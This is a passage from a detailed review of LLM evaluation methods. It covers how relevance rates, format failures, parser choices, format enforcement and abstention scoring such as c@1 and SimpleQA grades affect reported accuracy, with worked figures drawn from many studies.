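Yang and Hou caution that the panel did not check the two families equally. It saw 70 of the 75 DeepSeek outputs that had scored zero, but only 24 of the 77 from Qwen. They therefore attribute the reversal to which outputs were checked as well as to the new scoring. The imbalance probably matters less than it appears to, because 49 of the 53 unchecked Qwen outputs were the ones that stopped without an answer. If the panel had accepted the other four, DeepSeek's lead would still have been 6.0 points. However, Yang and Hou did not have the full Qwen texts, so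 they could not check whether the parser had missed an answer in any of the 49.

The published counts imply that the panel accepted 53 DeepSeek answers and 13 Qwen answers, which gives these rates:

| | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| R | 88.4% | 97.7% |
| C, rule-based scorer | 93.7% | 76.8% |
| C, after the panel's check | 97.0% | about 95% |
| A, rule-based scorer | 82.9% | 75.0% |
| A, after the panel's check | 85.8% | 92.7% |

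The parser had already found nearly all the accepted answers, so the reversal came from judging correctness differently, not from finding missed answers. After the check, Qwen is still slightly more accurate when it answers, but DeepSeek leads overall because it answers more often.

A higher token limit could reverse the ranking again. With 8,192 tokens and the panel's check, DeepSeek's accuracy is 94.0%. Qwen would match that if 37 of its 49 missing answers (about 76%) turned out to be correct. That rate is well below its accuracy on the questions it answered, but those 49 problems may be harder than the rest. The panel can also be wrong. It judged 100 control answers without a mistake, but the rule-based scorer could already settle those, and the panel's three language models may share the same errors on less obvious cases.

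### Why models miss the format, and who is affected

Stored outputs show where a model put its answer, but not why. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* attributes Qwen3's missing "Answer:" lines to its training, which taught it to box final answers. Hugging Face's staff explained a similar failure differently. In October 2024 a leaderboard user, ChuckMcSneed, asked in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct* why that model scored so far below its base model in mathematics. The staff replied that it had not used the required closing sentence. They believed that heavily instruction-tuned models were losing the ability to pick up a format from examples.

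Either a trained habit or a weaker ability to learn from examples could lead a model to give a correct answer without the closing sentence. Telling these causes apart requires new outputs under a different prompt. Lyu's two main prompts differed only in whether they asked for a boxed answer. Asking for one reduced the share of the gain due to format from 86% to 79%, so the lack of an explicit request explains only a small part of that share.

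Whether a missed format matters depends on how people use the output. Hugging Face's staff initially defended the strict rule because they wanted to test whether models could both follow the examples and do the mathematics. Someone who reads "So it's 1/9" has the answer, but software that reads only the text between answer tags would get nothing from 85% of Llama's tumour measurements. A second reading could recover most of them. MedVision's took about 13 hours on two high-end processors for roughly half a million outputs, and repeating it can give slightly different results. None of these studies observed people using the outputs, so they can't show how often a user would find the answer in a long or badly formatted reply, or notice that the answer was wrong.

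## Experiments that change the instruction and keep the question

If a model answers a question correctly under one instruction but fails under another, the failure probably isn't due to missing knowledge. Experiments that change only the instruction can therefore trace a failure to the instruction, which rescoring stored outputs can't do. They don't show whether the model ignored the new instruction, made a mistake in following it, or became worse at answering the question itself.

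### Transforming the right answer

Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Abilities of Language Models Using Knowledge Tasks*, introduced the test that they published in 2026 as *KCIF*. It takes multiple-choice and true-or-false questions from five existing sets and adds an instruction about what to do with the answer. If the right option is "desks" and the instruction is to alternate capital and small letters, the expected output is "DeSkS". There are 13 types of instruction:

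| What the model must work on | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Text of the right answer | Write it in capitals; in alternating capitals; backwards; backwards in alternating capitals |
| Format of the right answer | Give a number to two decimal places; write a number in words; add a given string to the end |
| Value of the right answer | Add one if it is a number |
| The wrong options | Sort them; add one to any that are numbers; join their last letters |
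| All the options | Join their last letters; sort them, then join their last letters |

Only the last two instructions can be carried out without knowing the right answer.

The models reasoned first and then gave a final answer after the word "Response". More than 94% of outputs contained that word, and the scoring program also accepted other markers, so missing markers explain few of the failures. The program then required the answer to match the expected text exactly. The instructions were clear enough for people, since two computer scientists who tried 75 of them got 98.7% and 94.7% right.

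GPT-4o's accuracy was 36.2% lower, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's 90.5% lower, under the changed instruction than when the models only had to give the letter of the right option. These are relative declines, not percentage points. Both models date from 2024 and have been overtaken by newer ones, so the figures are out of date, but the experiment's design is still useful.

Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the difficulty of writing backwards rather than from ignoring the instruction. Language models process text in chunks that often contain several letters, which makes it hard to reverse a sentence, and an answer with one misplaced letter gets no credit. Two simpler comparisons avoid this problem. In one, models had to copy out the text of the right option instead of giving its letter, and accuracy fell by about 20% on average. Some models kept giving letters, and some stopped after their reasoning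 without giving a final answer.

The other comparison uses instructions that don't apply, such as to write numbers in words when the answer isn't a number. The expected output is the same as without the instruction, but accuracy fell by 5% to 20%. Neither missing knowledge nor a difficult transformation explains that fall.

#### Two overlapping lists of errors

For the eight instructions that change the right answer, Murthy and colleagues prepared two lists of likely mistakes on each question, one of instruction errors and one of knowledge errors. Instruction errors include giving a letter instead of the text, or giving the text without the change. Knowledge errors include every wrong option, changed or unchanged. Together the lists cover about 80% of errors.

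An output can be both an instruction error and a knowledge error, as when Gemma-2-9B wrote "clock", the wrong option without the required capitals, instead of "HEADPHONE". Their shares therefore can't be added up, and neither can be found by subtracting the other from the total. Suppose that of 100 errors, 60 are instruction errors, 45 are knowledge errors and 20 are neither. Then 25 are both, 35 are instruction errors only, and 20 are knowledge errors only.

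The lists also don't match the three-way sort. Llama-3.1-8B had to add "Date" to the right name and wrote "Samantha" instead of "SamanthaDate", which is an instruction error but also a relevant and correct answer to the question. "Clock" is relevant but incorrect. Irrelevant outputs, such as reasoning that never reaches an answer, are more likely to be errors that appear on neither list.

Models with similar scores can differ greatly in how many of those unlisted errors they make. On the instructions that change the text of the answer, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B had similar exact-match scores. But nearly 48% of all Llama's outputs were errors on neither list. Qwen did not show this pattern, and its instruction errors outnumbered its knowledge errors. Murthy and colleagues consider unlisted errors likely to be the more severe failures to follow instructions. But some may be right answers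 with a slip in the reversed spelling, so the 48% is not an estimate of Llama's irrelevant outputs. A three-way sort would need to record which option each output chose, if any, and separately whether the model changed it correctly.

### Asking for a wrong answer

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave Qwen3.5 models a normal instruction and then one that conflicts with the usual task. The conflicting instruction was to pick an incorrect option on multiple-choice questions, report the opposite sentiment for positive or negative texts, and return twice the answer on arithmetic problems. A model that gives the right answer to the original task has failed to follow the conflicting instruction.

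Their Instruction-Following Failure Rate (IFFR) counts these failures only on questions that the model got right under the normal instruction:

IFFR = questions with the original right answer under both instructions / questions with the right answer under the normal instruction

The table gives averages over three wordings of each instruction for RACE-Middle, a reading test for middle-school students, and MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems.

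| Model size (parameters) | RACE-Middle accuracy, normal instruction | RACE-Middle IFFR | MultiArith accuracy, normal instruction | MultiArith IFFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70.15% | 95.72% | 8.70% | 60.69% |
| 2 billion | 81.11% | 97.97% | 5.93% | 21.51% |
| 4 billion | 90.62% | 80.74% | 48.33% | 19.91% |
| 9 billion | 92.76% | 25.09% | 78.33% | 5.19% |
| 27 billion | 95.01% | 4.15% | 97.04% | 17.73% |

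On RACE-Middle, the smallest model picked the right option on almost every question it could answer, whatever the instruction. When told to avoid the right option, the largest model nearly always did. This is good evidence that it was following the instruction, since a model can't reliably avoid the right option without identifying it.

The rates in between are harder to interpret because a model that responded to the conflicting instruction by choosing at random would have an IFFR of 25% with four options, the same as the 9-billion-parameter model's. Wording can also matter more than size. On FinancialPhraseBank, a set of sentences from financial news, the same model had an average IFFR of 57.3% across the three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47.5 points. This implies a rate of about 5% with one wording and at least 85% with another.

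#### What the failure rate leaves out

On the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, Farajidizaji and Raina used first-token scoring, which can't detect irrelevant outputs. The results on these tasks therefore show whether an instruction changes which answer a model ranks highest, but not whether the model would have answered at all.

The arithmetic task does use written replies, but its scoring has a different problem. If the right answer is 12, the model should return 24. Only a reply of 12 counts as a failure, so a reply of 37 or an off-topic reply does not. On MAWPS, another set of arithmetic problems, the IFFR fell from 60.8% for the smallest model to 24.2% for the next size up. The larger model may have doubled more of its answers or produced more wrong numbers. Reporting how often each model returned exactly twice the right answer would settle this.

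The same gap affects the exception on MultiArith, where the IFFR rose from 5.19% to 17.73% between the two largest models. The 27-billion-parameter model returned the undoubled answer on about 31 of the roughly 175 problems it could solve. But the 9-billion-parameter model was weaker at arithmetic, and any arithmetic errors it made after the conflicting instruction would have lowered its IFFR.

Like conditional accuracy, the IFFR can suffer from selection effects, because its denominator counts a different set of questions for each model. For the smallest model on MultiArith, that set contained only about 16 of the 180 problems.

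### Changing the labels on the options

The change to the instruction can be much smaller than this. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* labels the same answer options with letters, digits or Roman numerals and tells the model to reply with only the label. On MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, 20 instruction-tuned models averaged 63.1% with digits, 42.2% with letters and 32.6% with Roman numerals under the study's exact-match scoring.

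For the harder MMLU-Pro, the study also reports how many outputs were permitted labels. Treating that share as R gives an approximate conditional accuracy:

| Model | Labels | R | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Digits | 100% | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| | Letters | 32.2% | 78.6% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Digits | 100% | 31.6% | 31.6% |
| | Letters | 7.1% | 55.7% | 3.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | Digits | 99.6% | 45.1% | 44.9% |
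| | Letters | 96.3% | 45.4% | 43.7% |

With letters, Llama got fewer than half as many right overall on the same questions, but its conditional accuracy was 25 points higher. The most likely explanation is a selection effect, in which Llama gave a valid letter more often on questions it could answer. OLMo-2 nearly always used the requested labels, and its conditional accuracy was almost the same with both sets.

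Many of the invalid outputs were probably answers in the wrong form. When the instruction asked for a letter, 7.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's outputs were permitted letters, but 96.9% were either letters or digits. If "3" meant the third option, most of these outputs were format failures and the true relevance rate was far higher. (Some digits may instead have been the text of a numerical option.)

A few of the study's figures for other models can't be right, because their accuracy is higher than their share of permitted labels. All the models ran in compressed form, and the 70-billion-parameter ones answered only about 600 of the MMLU-Pro questions.

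One of the experiments lets us estimate R from accuracy alone. The researchers deleted the text of the four MMLU options and left only the labels, so a model could only guess. If a quarter of valid guesses are right, C is 25% and R is A divided by 25%. Average accuracy was 23.3% with digits, 13.9% with letters and 13.0% with Roman numerals, which implies relevance rates of about 93%, 56% and 52%. Some of the responses without a label may have been sensible objections to the blank options.

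### When obedience gives a wrong answer

In the tests by Góral and colleagues, objecting was the best response. One of their prompts asks for 0 + 0, offers 1 and 4 as options A and B, and tells the model to answer only with A or B. A model that obeys gives a wrong answer. Models instead get credit for pointing out that neither option is right or for giving the correct answer, 0.

The experiment compared three versions of the prompt. One warned that the answer might not be among the options, one added nothing, and one told the model to choose an option even if both were wrong. On the arithmetic questions where neither option was right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99% with the warning and 0.1% without it. It chose correctly every time one of the options was right, so it could evidently do the sums. GPT-4o was also perfect when there was a right option, but when there wasn't, it scored only 0.9%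 even with the warning.

When the prompt tells the model to choose an option regardless, a low score is harder to call a failure, because a model that chooses one is following the instruction. Góral and colleagues argue that models should sometimes override such an instruction, for example when a wrong answer could be dangerous. A developer who needs predictable behaviour could reasonably disagree.

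In tests of models that are now old, rewording the instruction had a large effect on scores even when its meaning stayed the same. Llama 3.1-405B scored 42.5% with the original wording on one set of sums and averaged 80.2% over six wordings. Across the four models in that experiment, removing the instruction generally raised scores. Training had no consistent effect. With no warning in the prompt, Qwen2-Math-7B fell from 99% to 16% after training on human preferences. DeepSeekMath-7B fell from 92% to 12% after instruction tuning, then rose to 100% after preference training.

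Questions like these don't fit the three-way sort. A model that always followed the instruction would have an R of 100% and a C of 0%. "Neither is right" is the best available reply, but the sort would class it as irrelevant because it isn't an answer of the requested kind. A test that includes such questions should score them separately.

### Whether format demands make answers worse

So far the instructions have changed what counts as a good output. Many ordinary prompts change only the output's form, for example by asking for JSON, a text format with named fields that software can read. If such a request also makes the answers worse, developers can't raise R without affecting C.

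*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started much of this debate by comparing ordinary written answers with answers in strict formats. Strict formats tended to lower accuracy on reasoning tasks, but accuracy stayed almost the same if a model answered freely first and converted the answer afterwards. On DDXPlus, a medical diagnosis task, a strict JSON setting raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, possibly because it limited the answers the model could give.

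Critics, including the software company dottxt, objected that such comparisons were unfair. Imposing a strict format usually involves two changes at once. The prompt includes an instruction to use the format, and constrained decoding blocks any token that would break its rules. Researchers have to vary these changes separately to know which one lowers performance.

#### The request and the enforcement

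In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) gave six open-weight models, which anyone can download, the same questions with instructions for four different output formats. The questions covered mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. They searched for an answer even when an output broke the format, and a model judge graded the mathematics. Their accuracy figures therefore mostly don't count format failures as wrong answers.

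| Condition | Outputs in valid format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No format requested | n/a | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Most of the loss came from the request. Enforcement made far more outputs valid but didn't make more of them correct. It would still help users whose software can't read invalid outputs. If valid and invalid outputs were equally accurate, these users would get a usable correct answer about 32% of the time without enforcement and 51% with it.

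The format request seems to lower accuracy by changing how models reason. About 71% of the formatted outputs were shorter than the free-form ones, and answers changed from right to wrong most often where the length changed most. When the format was requested but not enforced, 24% of the answers that were right in free form became wrong. That alone would have lowered accuracy by about 15 points, but accuracy fell by only about 4, so many other answers must have changed from wrong to right. A single answer that changes after a format request is therefore weak evidence that the request harmed it.

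Letting the model answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second step significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Hidden reasoning before the formatted answer improved it in 43 and worsened it in 11. Three newer commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano) lost little or no accuracy on average from the formatting request alone, even when they answered in a single step.

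Enforcing a format can still reduce accuracy. When Lee and colleagues enforced XML, another structured format, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points. In the answer field, it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." A relevance rate based only on valid formatting would count these outputs as relevant, even though they contain no answer.

#### Why enforcement can also help

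Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement does no harm if the prompt, the required format and the reasoning stay the same. Their proof is short. At each step, let Z be the total probability of the permitted tokens. Blocking the others divides the probability of each permitted token by Z. If the rules allow the right answer, then

probability with enforcement = probability without enforcement / product of the Z values

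where the Z values are those along the path to the right answer. None is greater than 1, so the probability of the right answer can't fall.

Suppose an answer is one token long, and the model gives the right answer a probability of 60%, wrong but valid answers 20%, and invalid outputs 20%. Enforcement raises the probability of the right answer to 60/80, or 75%. For a single question, this is the same calculation as dividing A by R to get C. Enforcement also raises the probability of a wrong answer from 20% to 25%, which matters if users would rather get no answer than a wrong one.

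The proof holds the reasoning fixed, so it doesn't cover rules that change how the model reasons. Nguyen and colleagues accept that such rules could help or hurt. In one of their experiments, models joined the last letters of several names, and a second model then extracted the answer from the reasoning. Enforcing a valid answer in that second step, with the reasoning unchanged, raised accuracy by about 3 to 6 points for all six models.

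The two studies agree that enforcement is not the main cause of the losses but differ on whether it helps, partly because they score answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if their program can't extract it, so enforcement can raise accuracy just by making answers readable to the program. Lee and colleagues try to recover those answers, which removes most of that benefit. Neither study tested the strongest current models, which may lose less accuracy when asked for a specific format.

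The two-model example shows how a loss of accuracy caused by the format would combine with the selection effect. Suppose a new format instruction makes Model 1 answer as many questions as Model 2, but also lowers its accuracy by four points on both easy and hard questions. It would get 430 of 500 easy questions and 117 of 450 hard ones right. Its overall accuracy would rise from 48% to 54.7%, but its conditional accuracy would fall from 80% to 57.6%. Of that 22.4-point fall, 18.4 points would come from answering more hard questions and 4 from worse answers. An analyst would measure the 4 points directly by comparing accuracy under the two instructions on the questions the model answered under the old one.

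## Relevance rates observed in model comparisons

Ordinary model comparisons give many models the same questions and the same prompt. Some of them report how often each model gave a usable answer, so their tables show how far A and C differ in practice. Because A = R × C,

C − A = C × (1 − R)

so the difference can't exceed the share of irrelevant outputs. At an R of 99%, A and C are at most one point apart. At an R of 60%, they can be up to 40 points apart. Most of these studies measure R with a parser, so the outputs they class as unusable include some format failures.

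### Two medical tests

C takes some care to calculate from Hariprasad's tables. The headline accuracy uses each model's most common answer to a question across the five prompts, while the UNKNOWN rate counts every output. Averaging the accuracies for the five prompts puts both rates on the same 1,000 outputs. These are the results for MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions with four options:

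| Model | A | R | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 45.7% | 99.2% | 46.1% |
| Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion) | 41.2% | 89.5% | 46.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.9% | 95.3% | 45.0% |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 37.0% | 97.9% | 37.8% |
| Meditron-7B | 23.7% | 77.2% | 30.7% |

Llama 3.2 leads Phi-3 Mini by 4.5 points on A but barely leads on C. Unless Phi-3 Mini's outputs without a readable letter were mainly on the harder questions, those outputs, 10.5% of its total, explain its lower score. The ten-token limit caused some of them, so a higher limit might have closed part of the gap. Gemma 2, by contrast, nearly always gave a letter, so its low score reflects wrong answers.

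Hariprasad argues that Meditron-7B has substantial medical knowledge but can't express it in the required form. The MedQA figures only partly support this. When Meditron gave an answer letter, it was right 30.7% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Its accuracy was 4% with one prompt and between 26.5% and 30.5% with the other four, so most of its missing answers probably came from that one prompt.

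On PubMedQA, four of Meditron's ten or so usable answers were correct, so C is about 40%, with a Wilson interval from about 17% to 69%. The interval includes both the 33% expected from random guessing among yes, no and maybe, and the 61% that Llama 3.2 achieved when it answered. Some of the ten may be answers to the same question under different prompts, which would make the estimate even less certain.

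The second test included more models, and their relevance rates were lower. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models the studies behind a medical review and asked whether a treatment made some outcome higher, lower or no different. The models had to finish with one of five permitted answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. Eight models gave a permitted answer less than 60% of the time, and OpenBioLLM 8B never did. Only two models, both versions of Llama 3.3 70B, always gave one.

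On average, 58.1% of a model's valid answers were correct. Polzak and colleagues conclude that instruction-following errors alone can't explain the poor results, which is clearly right for the stronger models. Llama 3.3 70B's mistakes were all valid but wrong answers, and the best model, DeepSeek V3, scored only 62.4% overall. But an average across models is a poor guide to the eight with low relevance rates. A model with an R of 50% and a C of 58% would score 29%, and irrelevant outputs would account for 50 of the 71 points it lost.

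The study's parser also missed some good answers. It ignored capitalization but not formatting marks, so it rejected a correct "Lower" from DeepSeek V3 because the word was in bold. The prompt put its field names in bold, which may have encouraged the model to do the same. Removing the marks before comparing answers would have raised both R and A.

### Failure counts that are not relevance rates

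Some studies publish a figure that resembles a relevance rate but measures something else. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) gave small models a question and a Wikipedia passage containing the text of the right answer. Pandey sorted 2,588 failures from four models and labelled between 61% and 100% of each model's failures "irrelevant generation", meaning text with no meaningful overlap with the passage.

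This definition probably also includes plain wrong answers. Pandey has a separate category for wrong names, but it covers names taken from the passage, such as "Liam Neeson" for the director of *Schindler's List*. A wrong director's name recalled from training might not overlap with the passage. Pandey also selected passages because they contained the answer's text, so the passage for a question about Jutland might mention Denmark in an unrelated context. A reply could then address the question without overlapping with the passage.

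Pandey's example of irrelevant generation is a borderline case. When asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, a model replied that it is "a large body of water". The reply doesn't name a country, so it is irrelevant under the definition used here, but it is also a false statement about the peninsula.

The rates depend heavily on the definition. The 7-billion-parameter model got about 23% of the questions right by exact match. Of its failures, 61% were labelled irrelevant generation and 24% were refusals. If all the outputs labelled irrelevant really were irrelevant, R was about 34% and C about 66%. If they were all wrong answers instead, R was about 81% and C about 28%. Relabelling the outputs against the questions is the only way to tell which pair of figures is closer to the truth.

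Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, counted format failures to check that these weren't the main reason models fail at long tasks. The models they tested looked up numbers in a supplied list and kept a running total over many turns, giving each total between answer tags. An output failed the format check if it had no tags or no valid whole number between them.

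The failure rate was usually around 10% and tended to be higher for smaller models. Qwen3-8B often failed by writing a whole sum, such as "39 + 51 = 90", where only the total was allowed. This is a format failure because the output contains an answer. In one setting, Gemma 3 12B's failure rate rose to 100% because the conversation had filled its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process.

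Even a 10% rate of format failures could have a large effect on the study's strictest measure, which requires every total so far to be right. After seven turns, fewer than half the runs would be free of format failures if a tenth failed independently at each turn, but 90% would be if the same runs failed every time. Failures don't accumulate this way when accuracy is measured at a single turn. Sinha and colleagues also inserted wrong totals, in the correct format, into the record of earlier turns. For models that answered without reasoning first, accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong totals rose. The format of the record was the same throughout, so this is better evidence that the models were making mistakes in the task itself.

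Counts of broken rules measure relevance even less directly, because a reply that runs to 120 words instead of 100, or omits a required follow-up question, breaks a rule but still answers the query. In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) tested 13 model configurations on 600 business support queries, with rules on length, tone, layout and permitted topics. A model judge found from 660 violations for GPT-5 to 1,330 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, or roughly one to two per response, and marked 76% to 88% of the responses correct.

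Tripathi and colleagues define a correct response as one that also follows all the instructions, but their grading prompt for correctness didn't include the instructions. In practice, they therefore scored the two separately, which makes their results more useful here. The closest figure to R in their table is the share of responses that didn't abstain. GPT-4.1-mini was correct on 86% of queries and abstained on 5%, while o4-mini was correct on 78% and abstained on 16%. When they answered, o4-mini was correct about 94% of the time and GPT-4.1-mini about 91%.

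### Model size and training

Larger models often have higher relevance rates, but there are many exceptions. *BERT-as-a-Judge* lists how often a parser found no answer on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, for several sizes of the same model family:

| Family | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Outputs with no answer found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | 12.5%, 6.2%, 4.9%, 3.6% |
| Falcon 3 | 1, 3, 7 | 11.2%, 2.0%, 1.1% |
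| LFM2 | 0.35, 0.7, 1.2, 2.6 | 7.1%, 18.1%, 6.7%, 10.0% |
| Apertus | 8, 70 | 4.9%, 21.2% |

The rate falls steadily as model size increases for Gemma and Falcon, but follows no clear pattern for LFM2. For Apertus, it is four times as high in the larger model as in the smaller one.

Size predicts unreadable outputs even less reliably across model families than within them. In *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026), the parser couldn't read 16.4% of outputs from Nemotron-9B but only 0.4% from Llama-3.2-3B, a model a third its size. Nemotron's rate also varied by task, and was 29.8% on questions about contracts but 0.4% on another of the three legal datasets.

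Models with specialised training often have low relevance rates. All four medical models that Polzak and colleagues tested gave permitted answers less than 60% of the time, compared with four of the 20 general models. One of those four general models was Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters.

Training on the test's own task can have the opposite effect. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) compares an untuned model with versions fine-tuned to judge whether claims containing numbers are true. The tuned versions always gave a readable answer. The untuned model gave one for only 175 of the 717 claims in a Spanish group that the researchers had altered from true to false. It was right on 73.7% of those 175, or 18.0% of the whole group. On this group, tuning raised accuracy by 23.4 percentage points if unreadable answers are left out and by 79.1 points if they are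 counted as wrong.

The researchers place the true gain between these figures, which assumes the missing answers would have been no more accurate than the ones the model gave. If all 542 missing answers had been right, the gain would have been only 3.5 points, but this is very unlikely because the untuned model answered least often where it was least accurate. Among claims that were false both before and after the alteration, it gave a readable answer 57.5% of the time, and about 97% of those answers were correct.

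Comparisons between different models can't show that size or specialised training caused a low relevance rate, because the models differ in many other ways. In the study by Polzak and colleagues, the OpenBioLLM models had an input limit of about 8,000 tokens, while several general models had a limit of 131,000. Longer inputs had to be split into pieces. When the researchers supplied only the abstracts of the studies, the accuracy of the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1 70B rose by 24.8 points, so input length may have been part of its problem. Models also differ in their training data and expected prompt layout, and even models in the same family can differ in more than size.

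### Thresholds for leaving a model out

When R is very low, some researchers drop the model from part of their analysis. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 1,000 short Russian texts each. They asked the models which of ten basic human values, such as security or tradition, each text expressed, and counted invalid outputs as wrong. To study which values models confuse with each other, they kept only models with at least 80% valid outputs. This removed Phi-3-Medium, which had 57.7%.

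The exact threshold didn't matter here, since the next-lowest model had 94.8% valid outputs. Pooled together, the remaining 20 models had about 99.1% valid outputs, an A of 68.3% and a C of about 68.9%. Chetvergov and colleagues kept Phi-3-Medium in the overall accuracy table, so readers can see that it failed.

A threshold of 80% would be too loose for many comparisons, since it allows A and C to differ by up to 20 points. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), which tests how models cope with compressed text, reports accuracy gains only where its parser could read at least 95% of the baseline outputs. Shorter outputs are easier for the parser to read, so compression could otherwise seem to make a model more accurate. Of 80 combinations of model, dataset and condition, 45 fell below 95%.

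It makes more sense to apply a threshold to each combination than to a whole model, because R can change drastically with the prompt. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) also asks models to state their confidence as a number. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, the parser could read this number in 0.2% of Mistral-7B's outputs with one wording of the prompt and 98.8% with another. The study's 80% threshold removes the first result and keeps the second.

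The reason for missing answers can matter as much as their number. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), a test of Australian clinical rules, left out Qwen 3.8 27B because 67 of its 284 replies were empty and the rest would have been a biased subset of the questions. It kept Claude Haiku 5.5, which declined to answer 20.4% of the questions. The two rates are similar, but the answer form offered declining as an option, so a decline was a valid response, while an empty reply may just be a fault in the service.

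### Current models and unusual formats

With strong current models and an ordinary answer format, R is usually so close to 100% that A and C nearly agree. The distinction matters more for small, untuned or specialised models. It can also matter for a strong model when the format is unusual or the model often declines to answer. Epstein's results include both kinds of model:

| Model | A | R | C |
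|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.0% | 99.3% | 92.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.9% | 100% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.6% | 97.8% | 81.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.1% | 96.4% | 72.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8% | 85.3% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 54.7% | 79.6% | 68.8% |

Here R is the share of scored questions that a model didn't decline. Of the 28 models on the board, 24 declined fewer than 5%. Claude Sonnet 5 leads Kimi K2.6 by 8.3 points on A but by only 0.3 on C. Claude Haiku 5.5 ran through a different service, which may have added instructions, so the service may account for part of its high rate of declining. These rates are a poor measure of format failures, because the service used for most of the models forced replies into the required form, and Epstein excluded the few that a parser still couldn't read.

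Models can also answer almost every time without such enforcement. Yu and colleagues found a valid label in 98.49% of all outputs in their study of responsibility and blame. Many small models also find it easy to choose from fixed categories. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) had models sort documents into 16 types. Out of 38,377 documents, gpt-oss-20b gave an unreadable reply on 9 and the older Mistral 7B on 2,771. Leaving out the unreadable replies raised Mistral's accuracy by about three points but didn't change which prompts worked best.

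The rate of unusable outputs varies more between models when answers are longer free text. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to adapt laboratory procedures, with ten attempts at each of 149 tasks. Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models gave no unusable outputs. The rate was 4.2% for Kimi K3, 7.1% for Gemini 3.6 Flash (all refusals) and 12.1% for GLM 5.2. Unusable outputs scored zero, but they can't explain Claude Opus 5's lead of 59.2% to at most 47.1% for any other model. Even if GLM 5.2 had scored 47.1%, its average on usable outputs would have been 53.6%, still below Claude Opus 5's score.

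Blank replies lowered the score of Gemini 2.0, an older model tested in *Beyond Accuracy*. It left 20.5% of the multiple-choice statistics questions blank and scored 54.8% overall, so it was right on at least 69% of the questions it answered. The best models in that test were highly accurate and left very few questions blank.

A format that doesn't suit the question can lower R even for a strong model. In Temkit's yes-or-no test, where Claude Opus 4.6 often hedged, the parser couldn't read 22.3% of its replies. An 80% threshold would have excluded the model, but Temkit kept it in the main analysis and flagged the problem. In one baseline condition of *CAVEWOMAN*, the parser could read only 3.7% of a Claude Sonnet model's outputs on a set of common-sense questions. The researchers attribute the model's apparent five-point accuracy gain under compression to the parser.

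## Tests that score declined answers separately

If a user will act on whatever a model writes, "I don't know" may be the best reply available, but a list of further questions in place of an answer never is. Researchers who want to reward abstentions without rewarding such lists have to separate abstentions from other replies in the irrelevant class and decide how to score them relative to wrong answers.

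### c@1

This problem is older than language models. A US contest for question-answering systems, TREC, let entrants leave questions unanswered in 2001. It reported how many questions each system answered and how many of those answers were right, but did not combine the two figures. Peñas and Rodrigo (2011), in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response*, proposed a combined score called c@1. If R is the share of questions answered, then

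c@1 = A + A × (1 − R)

Each unanswered question receives credit equal to the system's overall accuracy, which means setting q to A in the earlier formula for irrelevant outputs.

Peñas and Rodrigo rejected other ways of crediting unanswered questions. A fixed credit of one half ranks systems in the same order as scoring +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, but it gives good and poor systems the same credit for each unanswered question. A credit equal to C, the share of answered questions that the system got right, has the same effect as excluding unanswered questions. A system could then answer the one question it was sure of, skip the rest and score 100%. On a 500-question test, c@1 would give that system 0.4%.

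Two systems from a 2009 contest with 500 questions illustrate the c@1 measure. One got 237 right and 156 wrong and left 107 unanswered. The other answered every question, getting 236 right and 264 wrong. Both had an accuracy of 47%, but the first had a c@1 score of 58% and the second 47%.

The measure still rewards some guessing. An extra answer raises c@1 if its chance of being right is above a threshold of roughly A/(2 − R). This threshold was 39% for the first system.

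### SimpleQA's three grades

Many current tests follow SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, each with a single answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, had a model judge give every reply one of three grades:

- **Correct:** the reply contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it.
- **Incorrect:** the reply contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges.
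- **Not attempted:** the reply doesn't give the full reference answer but doesn't contradict it either.

The researchers read 300 graded replies, 100 with each grade, and disagreed with the judge on two.

They report the share of all questions answered correctly, which is A, and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, which they call "correct given attempted". The second is C with "attempted" in place of "relevant". The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two:

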